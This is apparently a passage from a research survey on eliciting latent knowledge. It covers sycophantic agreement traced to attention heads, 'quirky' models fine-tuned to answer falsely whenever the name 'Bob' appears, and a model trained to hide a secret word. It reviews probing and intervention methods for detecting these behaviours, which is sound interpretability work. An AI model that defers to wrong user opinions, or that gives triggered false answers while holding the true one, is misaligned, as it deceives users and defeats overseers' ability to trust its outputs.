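A model that switches to the user's answer is lying only if it still holds its first one. It may instead have changed its estimate, since a chemist's opinion is some evidence about chemistry. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes the behaviour as updating towards the user's belief more than the evidence justifies. It also reports that models' representations currently entangle this excessive updating with the useful habit of accepting corrections. If so, the model may have no separate record of its own estimate once it has read the user's opinion.

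Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used interventions to find where a user's opinion enters the model's computation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion and wrongly with it. As a control, they swapped the letters of two choices in a version without an opinion. If the correct answer, "helium", moves from D to B, the model's answer should also change to B.

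They copied the state at the last word from the plain question into each of the other two versions and measured how far the answer moved back. They scaled the preference for the original letter over the new one so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. For example, if the preference is 4 in the plain run, −2 after the opinion and 1 after the copy, the recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or one half.

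Copying the state had almost no effect before layer 17 with the swapped letters, but it began to restore the answer around layer 12 with the opinion. So information from the opinion reaches the end of the prompt several layers before the model looks up its answer, and then biases the look-up.

Chen and colleagues traced the early effect to a few attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Probes could read the user's wrong answer from these heads but read the correct answer poorly. Disabling a small set of them removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions and hardly changed accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma models of similar size, more heads carried the opinion.

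Further tests checked whether the heads respond to the opinion or only to its wording. In one, the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element". In others, the questions had no answer letters, or the user gave the opinion after the model had already answered. Each time, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", without proposing an answer, four of the ten were the same. Some of the other heads encoded the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress that answer.

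This is the clearest case so far of researchers finding something like a human-belief variable in a language model and removing it. The model then answers as it would have if the user had given no opinion. But the user states the opinion outright, and the model doesn't need it to answer the question. The vault's owner can't disable *h*₃ to see what remains, because the predictor needs that unit as its forecast of the camera image.

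Even if two kinds of behaviour can be separated in a model's activations, an intervention may not be able to target just one of them. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a linear boundary separates a model's agreement with true claims from its agreement with false ones. But pushing activations along a direction computed from both kinds of agreement together did not appear to affect one more than the other.

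### Models trained to give false answers

In all these experiments except the Othello one, the researchers looked for false answers or beliefs that the model produced without special training. Researchers can also train a model to give false answers. In 2023, Alex Mallen and his co-authors fine-tuned language models on twelve sets of questions to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. These "quirky" models were meant for testing ways of eliciting latent knowledge, since the researchers know both the true answer and the answer the model will give.

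They trained linear probes on prompts without Bob and tested them on prompts with him. In the middle layers, the probes usually produced the true answer even though the model then gave a false one. The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between the truthful and untruthful contexts. It recovered 75% when they trained the probe only on easier questions and tested it on harder ones.

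The second figure matters more for the vault because the split resembles the position of the owner, who can label easy runs and wants correct readings in hard ones. But these results come from probes, so they don't show that the model used the information. The fine-tuning also gave the model a visible cue (the name) and a fixed pattern of errors, neither of which comes with a thief's deception.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a model trained to hide a secret word gives hints about it but never says it. The researchers used the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last one to see which words it favours. They also used sparse autoencoders, and when the word was "smile", a feature for it was active across much of the response. Both techniques read the activations without changing them. The model needs the word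 to produce good hints, so finding it inside is less surprising than finding a fact that the task does not require.

### Checks and missing cases

The table compares the four studies from 2025 and 2026 that intervened on belief, opinion or truth.

| Study | Do truth and belief differ in the tests? | What the intervention changes | Erasure or disabling | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Only in the BigToM stories | Whole vectors and linear subspaces | Blocked attention between sentences, but did not erase the variables | Same steps in BigToM, in different subspaces |
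| Steele and colleagues | Yes, for the main result | Linear subspaces | Erasing the selecting subspaces ruined the answers | Held-out stories, other verbs, materials instead of colours |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, by selection | Whole attention heads | Disabling a few heads removed most of the agreement | Worked for other ways of stating an opinion, not for "Are you sure?" |
| Ying and colleagues | In two of the data sets | Single linear directions | Erased directions to test probes, not answers | Small effects on new factual questions |

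All four studies used simple alignment maps or none, so the theorem about unrestricted maps does not undermine them. Steele and colleagues come closest to passing every check, but they ran their wording test on only one model and built all their stories from a few templates.

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. Steele and colleagues wrote the cup's real colour into the story, Chen and colleagues used exam questions with an answer key, and Mallen's team designed the errors themselves. The researchers also used these answers in training or in choosing test cases. Chen and colleagues needed the answer key to find the questions on which an opinion misled the model, and Steele and colleagues trained one of their searches on the real colours.

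This is hard to avoid entirely, because nobody can score a reading without knowing what it should have been. Researchers can get closer by keeping the answers from whoever runs the search and using them only for the final score, as Mallen's team did with the harder questions. For the stories about Anna, they would train on stories in which she is right, or in which a reader can easily see that she is wrong. They would test on stories in which a deception also fools the reader and no sentence states the real colour, so the model would have to infer it. If the subspace then gave the colour that Anna and the reader expect, the search would have found a human-belief variable.

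Even that experiment would use deceptions its designers understood. The worry in the 2021 report is about a plan that no person can follow, and none of the experiments here includes one.
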